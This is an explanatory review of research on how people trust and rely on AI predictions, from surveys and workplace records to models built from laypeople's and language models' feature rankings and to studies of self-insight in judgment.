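People also make many of the recommended decisions for their own reasons. Before the tool existed, hotline workers already investigated most of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label. Judges detained 46% of the defendants whom the bail algorithm recommended detaining, but the release rate fell by only 14 percentage points at the score where its advice switched from release to detention. As in the laboratory, measuring reliance requires comparing people's decisions with what they do unaided, and Penda's hidden alerts provided that comparison.

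### Where the records differ from laboratory results

The bail records fit the laboratory finding that people using an AI usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better predictor. The Kenyan records resemble the experiments in which radiologists and physicians relied too little on good advice.

The hotline workers seem to have handled wrong predictions better than participants in most laboratory experiments. They investigated many families whose displayed scores were much too low, whereas inexperienced radiologists often accepted a mammogram rating that experimenters had made wrong on purpose. One likely reason is that the hotline workers had a separate source of information, while the radiologists had to find the error using the same image that the AI had supposedly assessed. The tasks and errors were also very different, so this comparison doesn't show that people are generally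 more careful at work than in experiments.

All these records concern trained professionals, who have handled many similar cases and can often consult files, colleagues or the patient. People who ask a website to estimate a rent or a chatbot about a rash usually have much less to check the answer against, so they would probably find it harder to compensate for a fault like the one in Allegheny County. But experience doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the judges who improved on the bail algorithm had about as many years on the job as those who did worse.

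## Surveys of trust and how they compare with behaviour

Workplace records show how small groups of professionals used predictions, but seldom what they thought of them. Pollsters ask tens of thousands of people what they think of AI, and some also ask how they use it, but most of the questions are about AI in general. Few researchers have compared people's answers with those same people's behaviour.

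### Trust and unchecked use in 47 countries

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the research. The questions covered AI systems in general and three uses: healthcare, human resources, and generative AI such as ChatGPT.

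The best-known result is that 54% of people are "wary about trusting AI", a group that includes the undecided. In advanced economies, for example, 39% trusted AI, and the researchers describe the other three in five as "unwilling or unsure". The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, makes the stronger claim that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI".

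Trust in this survey also covers more than accuracy. People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society. Confidence in the law and in the organisations that develop and use AI was the strongest predictor of trust in the researchers' statistical model. Someone could therefore expect a chatbot to answer correctly but report low trust because they doubt the law protects their data.

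According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the survey included more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally and regularly used AI at work. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The two in three are presumably a share of the workers who use AI, since many of the others would have no output to evaluate.

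This result comes closer to measuring over-reliance than a trust score does, but it counts workers rather than pieces of work, so it doesn't show how much output went unchecked. Leaving output unchecked can also be sensible. Suppose an AI drafts 100 routine emails, each takes a minute to check, and two contain a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix. Checking them all takes 100 minutes and saves 20. If the AI instead fills in 100 invoices and ten contain a mistake that takes an hour to fix, the same 100 minutes of checking saves ten hours. Skipping the checks makes sense for the emails but not for the invoices, yet a worker who skipped them would give the same survey answer in both cases.

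Gillespie's team had asked people in 17 of the countries similar questions in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of the 17 countries. The researchers suggest that people learned about the new tools' limitations by using them. People may also have had different programs in mind the second time, because chatbots had become much more familiar.

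In emerging economies, 57% of respondents trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age and education. But the survey was online, so it missed people without internet access, who make up more of the population in Nigeria than in Norway.

### Developers who use tools they distrust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of them used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2025 survey received over 49,000 responses. According to ADTmag (2026), 46% of developers in that survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. ADTmag also quotes a Stack Overflow analysis that puts trust at 29%, down from 40% in earlier years.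 The 33% and 29% figures may describe different groups of developers.

79% of developers used AI tools and 46% distrusted their accuracy, so at least a quarter did both if the same people answered both questions. Their behaviour may be reasonable. The most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite". A developer who expects such answers can run the code to see whether it works, so her distrust may lead her to test the tool's output rather than stop using the tool.

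Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but the company had changed its question about AI use. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the earlier wording as "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 Stack Overflow instead asked whether people used AI tools or agents in their job. A developer who uses a chatbot at work only to write emails could answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so any change in reported AI use between 2025 and 2026 may come partly from the wording. The respondents are also volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's website and mailing list.

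The 2025 figures on trust may already be out of date. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary of the newer results by the training company Ardan Labs, mentions areas where developers' confidence is growing.

### American adults

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, using a nationally representative panel. About half said they used chatbots, and about a quarter said they did so daily. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

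Opinions of AI were less favourable than these figures might suggest. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Younger adults use AI more than older ones, but people under 30 were the most likely to expect harm. These questions concern AI's consequences, and a person can fear those without doubting the answers AI gives her.

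Pew also asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Majorities cited possible inaccuracies and privacy, but the most common major reason, given by six in ten, was lack of interest. The share of non-users therefore can't serve as a rate of under-reliance. It includes people who may be missing good answers because they avoid chatbots for fear of errors, but also people who have nothing to ask and so aren't rejecting correct predictions.

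Surveys can also miss some AI use. In Pew's survey, one in ten adults weren't sure whether they had read an AI search summary. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of respondents didn't know that social media platforms use AI, and that over half of employees avoided revealing when they had used AI for their work. An anonymous survey should reduce, but may not remove, the incentive to hide AI use.

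### Students who rely on an AI they distrust

The meta-analyses of algorithm aversion mostly compared attitudes in some studies with behaviour in others. Researchers have to measure trust and reliance in the same people to learn how the two are related.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared pairs of short explanations from electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the explanations were wrong. At first the pairs had no labels, but later the researchers labelled the sources, sometimes swapping the labels. The students said which explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and talked through their reasoning.

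The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI because the assistants knew the subject and had taught it before. But they avoided asking the assistants for help because they feared looking incompetent or being a bother. They doubted AI's answers but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at 2 a.m. Another liked being able to check its answers in private, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

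Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently. Eight interviews can't establish that, especially since the students reported their own AI use. The interviews also compare AI with teaching assistants as sources of help, rather than comparing students who trust AI more with those who trust it less. Convenience could explain why these students used AI more than teaching assistants, even if the students who trusted AI most also used it most.

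The interviews give a plausible reason why people can use an AI often despite trusting it little. A student working at night is often choosing between an AI's answer and no answer. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she can test its answer on her problem, it makes sense to ask it even if she would trust a teaching assistant more.

### Trust scores and decisions by the same people

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) recorded decisions as well as attitudes. Its 208 online participants each saw eight claims, such as that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two short documents it had based the verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was right for four claims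 and wrong for four.

Participants used 73% of the AI system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Afterwards they rated ten statements from 1 to 5, including "I would characterise the AI system as honest" and "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". The average total was about 33 out of 50, close to the neutral score of 30. Participants therefore reported nearly neutral trust on average, while over-relying on wrong verdicts and showing some reluctance to use right ones. However, those who chose more research had not necessarily rejected the verdict.

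One of the researchers included the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). The thesis calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", while the original paper calls it "trust". Under either name, the score measures attitude, and several of the questionnaire's statements concern the system's honesty or its developers' good intentions.

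The correlation between this score and the share of verdicts a participant used was 0.425. People who reported more trust tended to follow the AI more, but the score accounts for only about 18% of the variation between participants (0.425 squared). Some of the rest must be chance, since each person made only eight decisions. Participants also answered the questionnaire last, so those who had found the verdicts convincing may have reported more trust for that reason. Because the correlation combines right and wrong verdicts, it doesn't show whether the more trusting participants made more mistakes.

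Both publications also report correlations for the three groups of participants, which saw different kinds of explanation. These correlations are −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, which are incompatible with the positive overall figure. Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall only if the groups differ greatly, with the more trusting groups also following the AI more. These groups were nearly alike, with average trust scores of 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0, and they used 52%, 58% and 54% of the AI's verdicts. Judging by the published significance tests, differences this small could add only about 0.01 to the overall correlation.

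Neither publication explains how the researchers calculated the group figures. Their average weighted by group size is −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between the trust score and how often participants said they had used the documents, so the group figures probably come from that analysis and are mislabelled. The positive overall correlation fits the other results better, because more trusting participants used the documents less, and Sun reports that participants accepted 64% of verdicts when they had not used the documents and 50% when they had.

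In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only 10–28% of people followed links to sources. The documents were one click away on the same screen, and the participants' task was to decide whether to rely on the AI. Workers who say they don't evaluate AI output may not have sources so close at hand or be asked to make that decision, so their habits may reflect the effort of checking as well as their trust in the AI.

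### What a trust score leaves out

General questions about trust in AI don't specify a prediction, so people answer them with different things in mind. When Pew asked what technology people first think of as AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. A person thinking of a film robot may give a low rating that doesn't reflect how much she trusts the rent website she uses.

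A survey question about trust doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, so the answers alone can't show whether people rely on it too much or too little. Suppose a translator says she distrusts AI but accepts 95 of 100 sentences from a program that translates only 60 correctly. At least 35 of the sentences she accepted are wrong, so she over-relies on it. Her colleague says he trusts AI but accepts only 80 of 100 sentences from a program that translates 98 correctly. He has rejected at least 18 correct translations, so he under-relies on it.

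The question also doesn't specify an alternative to AI. The students had a low opinion of AI partly because they compared it with teaching assistants, whom they were reluctant to ask. A patient might likewise trust a chatbot less than a doctor but still be better off consulting it than guessing.

These gaps matter less when pollsters compare answers over time. If the samples are similar and the wording stays the same, a fall in reported trust is evidence that opinion has changed, though not of whether the old or the new level was justified. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of AI chatbots whether they had ever used one, and the question named three examples. Pew has since changed the question, which could explain some of the apparent growth in use.

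Pollsters could measure something closer to reliance by asking about a specific choice. For example, they might tell people that a website's rent estimates are within €50 of the actual rent for nine flats in ten, and a letting agent's for seven in ten, then ask whose estimate they would use for an ordinary flat. Preferring the agent would suggest under-reliance on the website, at least among people who believed these rates and cared only about accuracy.

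## Models built from laypeople's feature rankings

People's opinion of an AI is separate from their knowledge of the subject it predicts. For example, someone who distrusts rent websites may still know that floor area affects rent more than a new kitchen does. Researchers can test this knowledge by asking laypeople which features matter, building a model that uses their answers, and measuring how well it predicts new cases. This checks whether the features people consider important are useful for prediction, but not whether people understand an existing model or would trust the new one.

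Researchers have used laypeople's rankings to decide the order in which a model checks features, to remove features, and to give some features more influence. Only some of these methods let the data correct a mistaken belief.

### Ranking the signs of COVID-19

The most direct test is *Comparing Humans and Algorithms in Feature Ranking* (Hanselle, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used rankings from 234 online participants without medical expertise to build models for 696 real patients, 63 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. The participants had ranked 11 yes-or-no features by their importance for telling whether a patient had the disease. Ten were symptoms, such as fever, and the other was contact with an infected person.

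Each model was a probabilistic scoring list. A doctor who uses one checks a single feature at a time, adds its points if the patient has it, and looks up the probability of infection for the total so far. She can stop as soon as the probability is clear enough, so a good list starts with the most informative features. The first stages of the researchers' example look like this:

| Feature checked | Points | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 | Total 5 |
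|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fatigue | +2 | 10% | – | 30% | – | – | – |
| Fever | +1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | – | – |
| Cough | +2 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

A patient with all three symptoms goes from 10% to 30%, then 40%, then 50%. A patient who has only fatigue also goes to 30%, but falls to 20% and then 10% as the doctor rules out fever and cough.

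To compare lists, the researchers calculated the expected entropy at each stage, which measures how uncertain the doctor will be on average. If a patient's probability of infection is *q*, the entropy in bits is

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

Entropy is 1 when the probability of infection is 50% and 0 when the doctor is certain either way. Expected entropy is the average of this value over all patients, and lower is better.

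Suppose 10 of 100 patients are infected. Before the doctor asks anything, each patient has a 10% probability of infection and an entropy of 0.469. She then learns that 40 patients have fatigue, and that 8 of them are infected, compared with 2 of the other 60. This lowers the expected entropy to 0.4 × H(0.2) + 0.6 × H(0.033) = 0.4 × 0.722 + 0.6 × 0.211 = 0.415. A question unrelated to infection would have left it at 0.469.

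Hanselle and colleagues built lists in five ways:

- For the data-driven list, an algorithm tried every remaining feature at each stage and kept the one that reduced expected entropy the most.
- Other lists followed the individual participants' rankings.
- A third set followed rankings that 90 of the participants had agreed on in groups of three.
- A fourth set used random orders.
- The last list came from a COVID-19 score that medical experts had agreed on and published in 2020.

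The algorithm also chose the points for every list except the experts', so laypeople decided only the order of the features. The algorithm could choose negative points, whereas the experts' list kept its original points, which were all positive. The researchers built the lists using two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits.

The data-driven list had the lowest expected entropy at every stage. Laypeople's lists did worse than random order for the first three features and consistently better from the fifth onward. Groups did about as well as individuals. The experts' list also started out worse than random order, and a doctor who used its first two features would have been more uncertain than before asking anything.

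Laypeople's later advantage over random order suggests that they could tell many useful features from useless ones. But this advantage has limited practical value, because every list eventually contains the same 11 features. Order matters most to a doctor who wants to stop after two or three questions, and laypeople's lists did badly with so few questions.

### A sensible belief that doesn't fit the sample

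People and the algorithm gave similar average ranks to most features, except fatigue and contact with an infected person. The experts ranked contact first and gave it three points, while the algorithm ranked it ninth on average. Among these patients, those who had met an infected person were slightly less likely to be infected, with a correlation of −0.1. Fatigue had the strongest correlation with infection, at 0.3, followed by cough, fever and limb pain, at 0.2 each. A random order starts with one of these four symptoms more than a third of the time, which helps explain how random orders could beat people who started with contact.

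Hanselle and colleagues suggest that people who knew they had met an infected person got tested even without clear symptoms. The data fit this explanation, since patients with a known contact were much less likely to have a fever or respiratory symptoms (both correlations were −0.4).

An invented town shows how this can reverse the effect of contact. Everyone with a known contact gets tested, but other people get tested only if they have symptoms:

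| | Known contact | No known contact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Infected | 100 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| People who get tested | 1,000 | 800 |
| Infected among those tested | 100 (10%) | 160 (20%) |

In the town as a whole, people with a known contact are five times as likely to be infected as others, but among those who get tested, they are half as likely. A layperson's decision to rank contact first is therefore correct for the town but not for the people at the test centre.

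The fair standard depends on the model's purpose. If doctors will use the list on patients who come for testing in the same way as those in the sample, they should treat contact as the algorithm did. But if the hospital starts testing everyone it admits, the reason for the negative correlation disappears, and a list that treats contact as a sign of lower risk could become dangerous. Hanselle and colleagues took their training and test patients from the same sample, so a belief that holds everywhere except in that sample could only lower a list's score.

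Shared mistaken beliefs may also explain why group rankings were no better than individual ones. Combining several people's judgments helps when they make different mistakes, but discussion is unlikely to correct a belief that most of the group shares.

The experts' poor start doesn't show that doctors understand COVID-19 less well than laypeople. The algorithm could give contact negative points in a layperson's list, whereas the experts' list always added three points for it. The experts also designed their score for doctors who would check every feature and compare the total with a threshold of 5, but the researchers turned it into a list that a doctor could stop partway through.

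### When there are only 93 patients

Hanselle and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training patients to see how much the algorithm depends on having enough data. That left about 93 patients, of whom about eight would have been infected. With so few cases, an algorithm can easily overfit, meaning that it fits coincidences in the training data that don't hold for other patients.

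The researchers also measured expected loss, counting a missed infection as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With these costs, a doctor should treat a patient as infected whenever the probability is above 1 in 11. The human lists now overtook the data-driven list, though mostly at late stages:

| List | Lower expected entropy than the data-driven list | Lower expected loss than the data-driven list |
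|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | From stage 7 | From stage 3 |
| Laypeople, alone or in groups | From stage 9 | From stage 7 |

The experts' list may have overtaken the algorithm's sooner than laypeople's lists did because its points were fixed in advance. The algorithm set the points in laypeople's lists using the same 93 patients, so those lists could still overfit.

Hanselle and colleagues conclude that human expertise and common sense do better than automated methods when data are scarce. Their results support this less strongly for laypeople than for experts. By the final stage, even a random order of features had a slightly lower expected loss than the data-driven list. Since a random order reflects no knowledge, some of the laypeople's late advantage probably came from the algorithm's overfitting rather than their knowledge of COVID-19.

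### Dropping survey questions

A data set can also be too small for its number of features. Social surveys often contain more questions than respondents, which makes overfitting likely, so it seems sensible to ask people which questions a model can ignore.

Filippova and colleagues (2019) tried building models from laypeople's feature rankings in the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants in this competition used data from a long-running study of families to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including the children's school grades and their grit, or perseverance. The organisers received 457 applications to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

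Filippova and colleagues asked experts and laypeople how important different variables were for different outcomes. They then kept only the variables that people considered important, gave the ratings to the prediction model as scores, or did both. Keeping only the chosen variables made predictions less accurate. Using the scores alone made them marginally worse than ignoring people's opinions.

Dropping a variable is risky because the model can't recover the lost information. If a programmer drops floor area because people have told her it doesn't matter for rents, no amount of data will reveal the mistake. Keeping a useless feature, such as the colour of the front door, is less risky because a good algorithm with enough data will learn to give it almost no influence. People also tend to think about causes, but a variable that causes nothing can still be a useful clue to something the survey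 didn't measure.

Other researchers have had more success with features chosen by people, though mainly by experts. Hanselle and colleagues cite McKay (2019), who found that a model with four features chosen from social-science knowledge could perform about as well as models with 10,000. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2006), who found that predictions were more accurate with features chosen by cardiologists than with every feature, and more accurate still with features selected automatically. In a study by Corrales and colleagues (2018), selection based on expert knowledge worked better than automatic selection for some combinations of data and algorithm.

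McKay's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Filippova's. If a model with four features can predict as well as one with 10,000, the other features add very little, and even perfect knowledge of which ones matter can't improve predictions much. McLanahan, an organiser of the challenge, took its results to mean that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables. Ranking the available features can't make up for missing variables.

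### Deleting words that have nothing to do with the subject

It may be easier to recognise an irrelevant feature than to rank the relevant ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, using a program that sorted online discussion group posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly sorted 94.0% of the posts set aside for testing. But many of the features it used, such as authors' names and words in the message headers, were useful only for those groups. On a new collection of 1,638 webpages about the same subjects, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

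The researchers recruited online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw ten posts, with the ten words in each that had most influenced the program according to LIME, and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the program without those words and showed the result to new workers. Ten people edited the original program in the first round, five more edited each of the ten new versions in the second, and another five edited each of the resulting 50 in the third, which produced 250 programs.

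On average, the edited programs were more accurate on the webpages, which the workers had never seen or heard of. Each sequence of three edits took just under 11 minutes. Workers removed about 200 words when the researchers picked posts that covered a wide range of influential words, and 157 when the researchers picked posts at random. The wider range also led to better programs. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove: 174 of the 200 were each chosen by at least half of them.

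Removing misleading words can make a model look worse if the test data contain the same misleading clues. The researchers had also made a cleaned version themselves, by removing many of the features that wouldn't be useful elsewhere:

| Program | Accuracy on posts from the same groups | Accuracy on new webpages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by the researchers | 88.6% | 69.0% |

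Anyone who tested the two programs only on posts would have concluded that the cleaning was a mistake. Hanselle and colleagues had no test data comparable to the new webpages, so we don't know whether relying on contact as a sign of COVID-19, as people did, would have improved predictions for patients from somewhere else.

The workers had some advantages over the people who ranked symptoms. They saw which words the program used, so they only had to recognise the bad clues. People asked to list the words that matter for telling Christian from atheist writing would have had no reason to mention message headers. The researchers also chose a program that they knew to be bad, which left plenty of room for improvement. They don't report the effect of deleting influential words at random, so part of the gain might have come from reducing the program's dependence on a few words, whichever words were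 removed.

### Asking laypeople for new features

People can also suggest features that nobody has collected yet. For *Crowdsourcing Predictors of Residential Electric Energy Usage* (2017), Wagy, Bongard and colleagues invited electricity customers in Burlington, Vermont, to a website about why some homes use more electricity than others. Visitors answered questions about their homes and added their own questions, which they thought would predict electricity use. The site began with six questions from experts and ended with 632, and 627 people gave 110,573 answers.

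The researchers used the answers to predict each home's electricity use over one winter. The average squared error was 0.883, compared with 1.031 when they shuffled the answers to each question among the participants. On this scale, predicting the average for every home would give an error of about 1, so the answers explained roughly 12% of the variation between homes. This is a modest result, but many answers were missing, and only about 68% of participants answered even the most popular question.

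Many of the customers' suggestions were useful. The second most important question in the model was how many televisions a home has, and the size of the home and the number of months a dehumidifier runs were also in the top ten. But five of the experts' six questions were among the 43 most important, compared with 38 of the other 626. This comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because the experts' questions had been on the site from the beginning and had more time to collect answers. The researchers tested a model that used both sets of questions, so their error figures don't show how much the customers' questions improved on the experts' six.

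The ranking also includes two questions that a layperson would probably, and sensibly, have put near the bottom. The third-ranked question was whether people use air conditioners on hot summer days, although the model was predicting winter use. Wagy and colleagues suggest that people who dislike heat may also dislike cold and turn up the heating. The seventh was whether people know most of their neighbours by first name, which may reflect something about the household or may be a coincidence. If these patterns are real, ranking the questions that low would have made the model less accurate.

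### Beliefs that the data can overrule

A bad suggestion did little harm in Burlington because the algorithm could discard it. Statisticians can guard against bad rankings in a similar way by starting with people's beliefs and revising them with data. People also like dividing the work between humans and algorithms. When participants in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) chose how to select a model's features, they picked an expert and an algorithm together 47.7% of the time, the expert alone 32.1% and the algorithm alone 20.2%.

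Suppose a programmer wants to know how much each extra square metre adds to the rent. People tell her €12, and she decides to give their answer as much weight as data from 20 flats. In the simplest case, her estimate is

(*n* × estimate from the data + 20 × 12) / (*n* + 20)

where *n* is the number of flats in the data. If 10 flats suggest €21, her estimate is €15. If 1,000 flats suggest €21, it is €20.82. The belief has a large effect when data are scarce and almost none when they are plentiful. With 10 flats, it helps if people are roughly right and does harm if they are badly wrong.

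In *Quantifying Human Bias and Knowledge to guide ML models during Training* (Viswanath, Shor and Kitaguchi, 2022), volunteers looked at 20 songs, learned which had been popular on Spotify, and ranked features such as danceability and loudness. The researchers combined the rankings in two ways and used the results as a neural network's initial settings, which training then adjusted. They trained the network on 500 songs with too many or too few hits, and compared it with a network that started from random settings.

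The researchers emphasise a case in which 40% of the training songs were hits and accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. But across all 16 comparisons in the 500-song results, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on average, and it fell in six of them. A network trained on the full, balanced collection reached 85.7%, so more representative data would have helped far more than the rankings did.

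Everything depends on how much weight the model gives to people's beliefs. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, propose a way to learn this from the data. Their ratings come from a language model, but the method would work in the same way with ratings from people. Each feature *j* has a rating *w*, and before seeing the data, the model gives it the following probability of being relevant:

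probability for feature *j* = *s* × *wⱼ*^η / (average of *w*^η over all features)

Here *s* is the expected share of relevant features, and η controls how much the ratings count. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and four features have ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5, which average 2. If η is 1, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. If η is 0, all four have a probability of 0.2 and the ratings make no difference. The method estimates η along with the other parameters, so it can remove the ratings' influence when they conflict with the data.

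Skinner and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which only 20 mattered, and 100 or 250 cases. They varied the quality of the ratings from random to perfect. Good ratings greatly reduced the error, especially with fewer cases, and in one comparison cut it to about a quarter. With random ratings, the method did about as well as the same model without ratings. An older method, LLM-Lasso, was less robust. With mediocre ratings, its error was up to 1.64 times that of an ordinary model without ratings.

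Human knowledge has helped in some studies and not in others, possibly in part because some methods rely too heavily on people's ratings. Such a method can do worse than one that ignores the ratings, even when they contain real information.

People can also express such beliefs as rankings instead of ratings. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026) converts experts' rankings into similar probabilities and lets experts rank only the features they know about. Ranking is much less work than judging every pair of features, which would take 55 comparisons for the 11 COVID-19 features.

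### Language models in place of people

Researchers now often ask a language model which features matter, because it can rate thousands of them at little cost. The model bases its ratings on their names and descriptions, much as a layperson does. *Identifying Key Predictors of Smoking Cessation Success* reports that GPT-4.1 could pick out the most important predictors of whether smokers would still be abstinent after 12 months, using only descriptions of the variables. The researchers note that nobody knows what criteria the model used for its scores.

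In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) compared two language models with standard statistical methods for choosing features on six data sets. They trained the same kind of prediction model on the features each method chose. For yes-or-no outcomes, they measured the probability that the prediction model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For numerical outcomes, they measured the share of variation that the predictions explained.

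| Method of choosing features | Share of features kept | Yes-or-no outcomes | Numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| mRMR (statistical) | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| LASSO (statistical) | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

Keeping every feature had the best average rank of the study's ten methods, which fits what Filippova and colleagues found when they dropped variables. Some of the smaller language model's disadvantage may come from how many features it discarded, not which ones. But even when the researchers limited the statistical methods to about a third of the features, those methods generally did better than the small language models. Both language models were old and weak by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would choose features.

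Memar and colleagues also tested how much the small model gained from understanding the feature names. They replaced the names with codes, or swapped them between features, while keeping the number of chosen features the same. For numerical outcomes, the share of variation explained was 0.20 higher with the real names than with codes, and 0.16 higher than with swapped names. For yes-or-no outcomes, the differences were only 0.02 and 0.01, and they varied between data sets. The benefit of knowing what a feature means can therefore depend heavily on the task.

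A language model can combine variable names with examples when it sees both. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested this on tasks such as predicting how far a beam bends, using examples that contradicted what the names suggested. The results are consistent with the names supplying an initial belief that the examples then update, as in the programmer's estimate of the price of a square metre.

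None of these experiments had laypeople rank the same features, so they can't show whether a language model would have done better than the 234 people who ranked signs of COVID-19. A language model might well reproduce their belief about contact, since it was trained on what people write.

### When the training data come from the wrong place

Collecting more data solves scarcity, but it doesn't help if the data come from the wrong place. Suppose the programmer's 1,000 flats are all near a university, where an extra square metre costs €21, and she wants to predict rents in the suburbs, where it costs €12. People who told her €12 were right about the suburbs, but her formula gives €20.82. To get close to the right answer, she would have to give their belief as much weight as many thousands of flats. She couldn't learn this from her data, because the belief looks wrong for every group of flats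 she could test it on.

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) argue in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* that data from one population can't reveal which relationships will hold in another, so a better model for the second population needs information from outside the data. To test whether a language model can provide that information, they asked language models how strongly and in which direction each feature should affect the outcome. They then pulled the prediction model's estimates of these effects towards the answers, rather than towards the usual target of zero. They trained the model on one group and tested it on another, such as heart patients from a different clinic's study or people from a different region.

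The language models' beliefs improved predictions for the new group on four of five data sets, reducing the squared error by up to 7.9%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers assigned the beliefs to the wrong features or reversed their direction at random, so the improvement came from the content of the beliefs.

On three of the data sets, however, the beliefs improved predictions for the original group as much as for the new one, which suggests they were mainly making up for a lack of data rather than protecting the model against a change of population. They clearly helped the model carry over to the new group on only one data set, which was large enough that they no longer helped with the original group. The beliefs also differed so much between language models that a bad choice could make predictions worse. Testing them on the original group could rule out the worst set but not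 identify the best.

The evidence that laypeople can protect a model in this way comes mainly from the workers who deleted words. The song rankings are weaker evidence, because the training songs had the wrong share of hits and the average gain was small. The workers knew that a person's name doesn't make a text Christian or atheist, which the discussion-group posts could not have shown. The people who ranked contact first were also right about how diseases spread, but the researchers tested their rankings only on patients for whom this didn't hold.

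## Whether people know which features a model uses

A person can know which features matter for rents without knowing which ones a rent website uses. Researchers test whether people know what a model uses by comparing their importance ratings with the model's behaviour, or by asking them to predict what the model will do. Ratings are hard to interpret because people can misjudge which features influence even their own judgments.

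### Stated weights and inferred weights

Psychologists infer how much each feature affects a person's judgments by fitting a formula to those judgments, a method called policy capturing. Suppose a woman estimates the rents of 60 flats ranging from 30 to 90 square metres, and her estimates rise by €8 for each extra square metre and €150 for a new kitchen. Floor area can change her estimate by up to €480, so it affects her estimates much more than the kitchen does. The researcher then asks her how important each feature is and compares her answers with the formula.

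The two can disagree even if she knows exactly how she estimates rents. If all 60 flats were between 50 and 60 square metres, floor area could change her estimate by only €80, and the kitchen would appear more important even though her method was the same. When she rated the features, she may have been thinking of flats in general rather than the ones in the experiment.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and found that people tended to overestimate their reliance on minor features and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. For example, someone might divide 100 importance points fairly evenly among six features when two of them account for nearly all the variation in her estimates.

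It may be easier to recognise weights than to state them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested whether people could pick out the weights inferred from their own judgments from a set that included other people's. Many could, which suggests that people know more about their judgments than they can put into numbers. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had inferred from their decisions. Doctors who can't recognise their own stated policy may be having trouble with the format, so failing to recognise the inferred one doesn't prove that they don't know how they prescribe.

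*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) concludes from this research that self-insight is real but partial, and that it depends on how researchers measure it. If a person's description of her policy doesn't match her judgments, she may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or be thinking of something the researcher didn't measure. For instance, she may say that light matters most when the researcher recorded only the number of windows. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares the policy researchers infer from a person's judgments with the policy she describes. A mistake in inferring the policy or in getting her to describe it can make her look less self-aware than she is.

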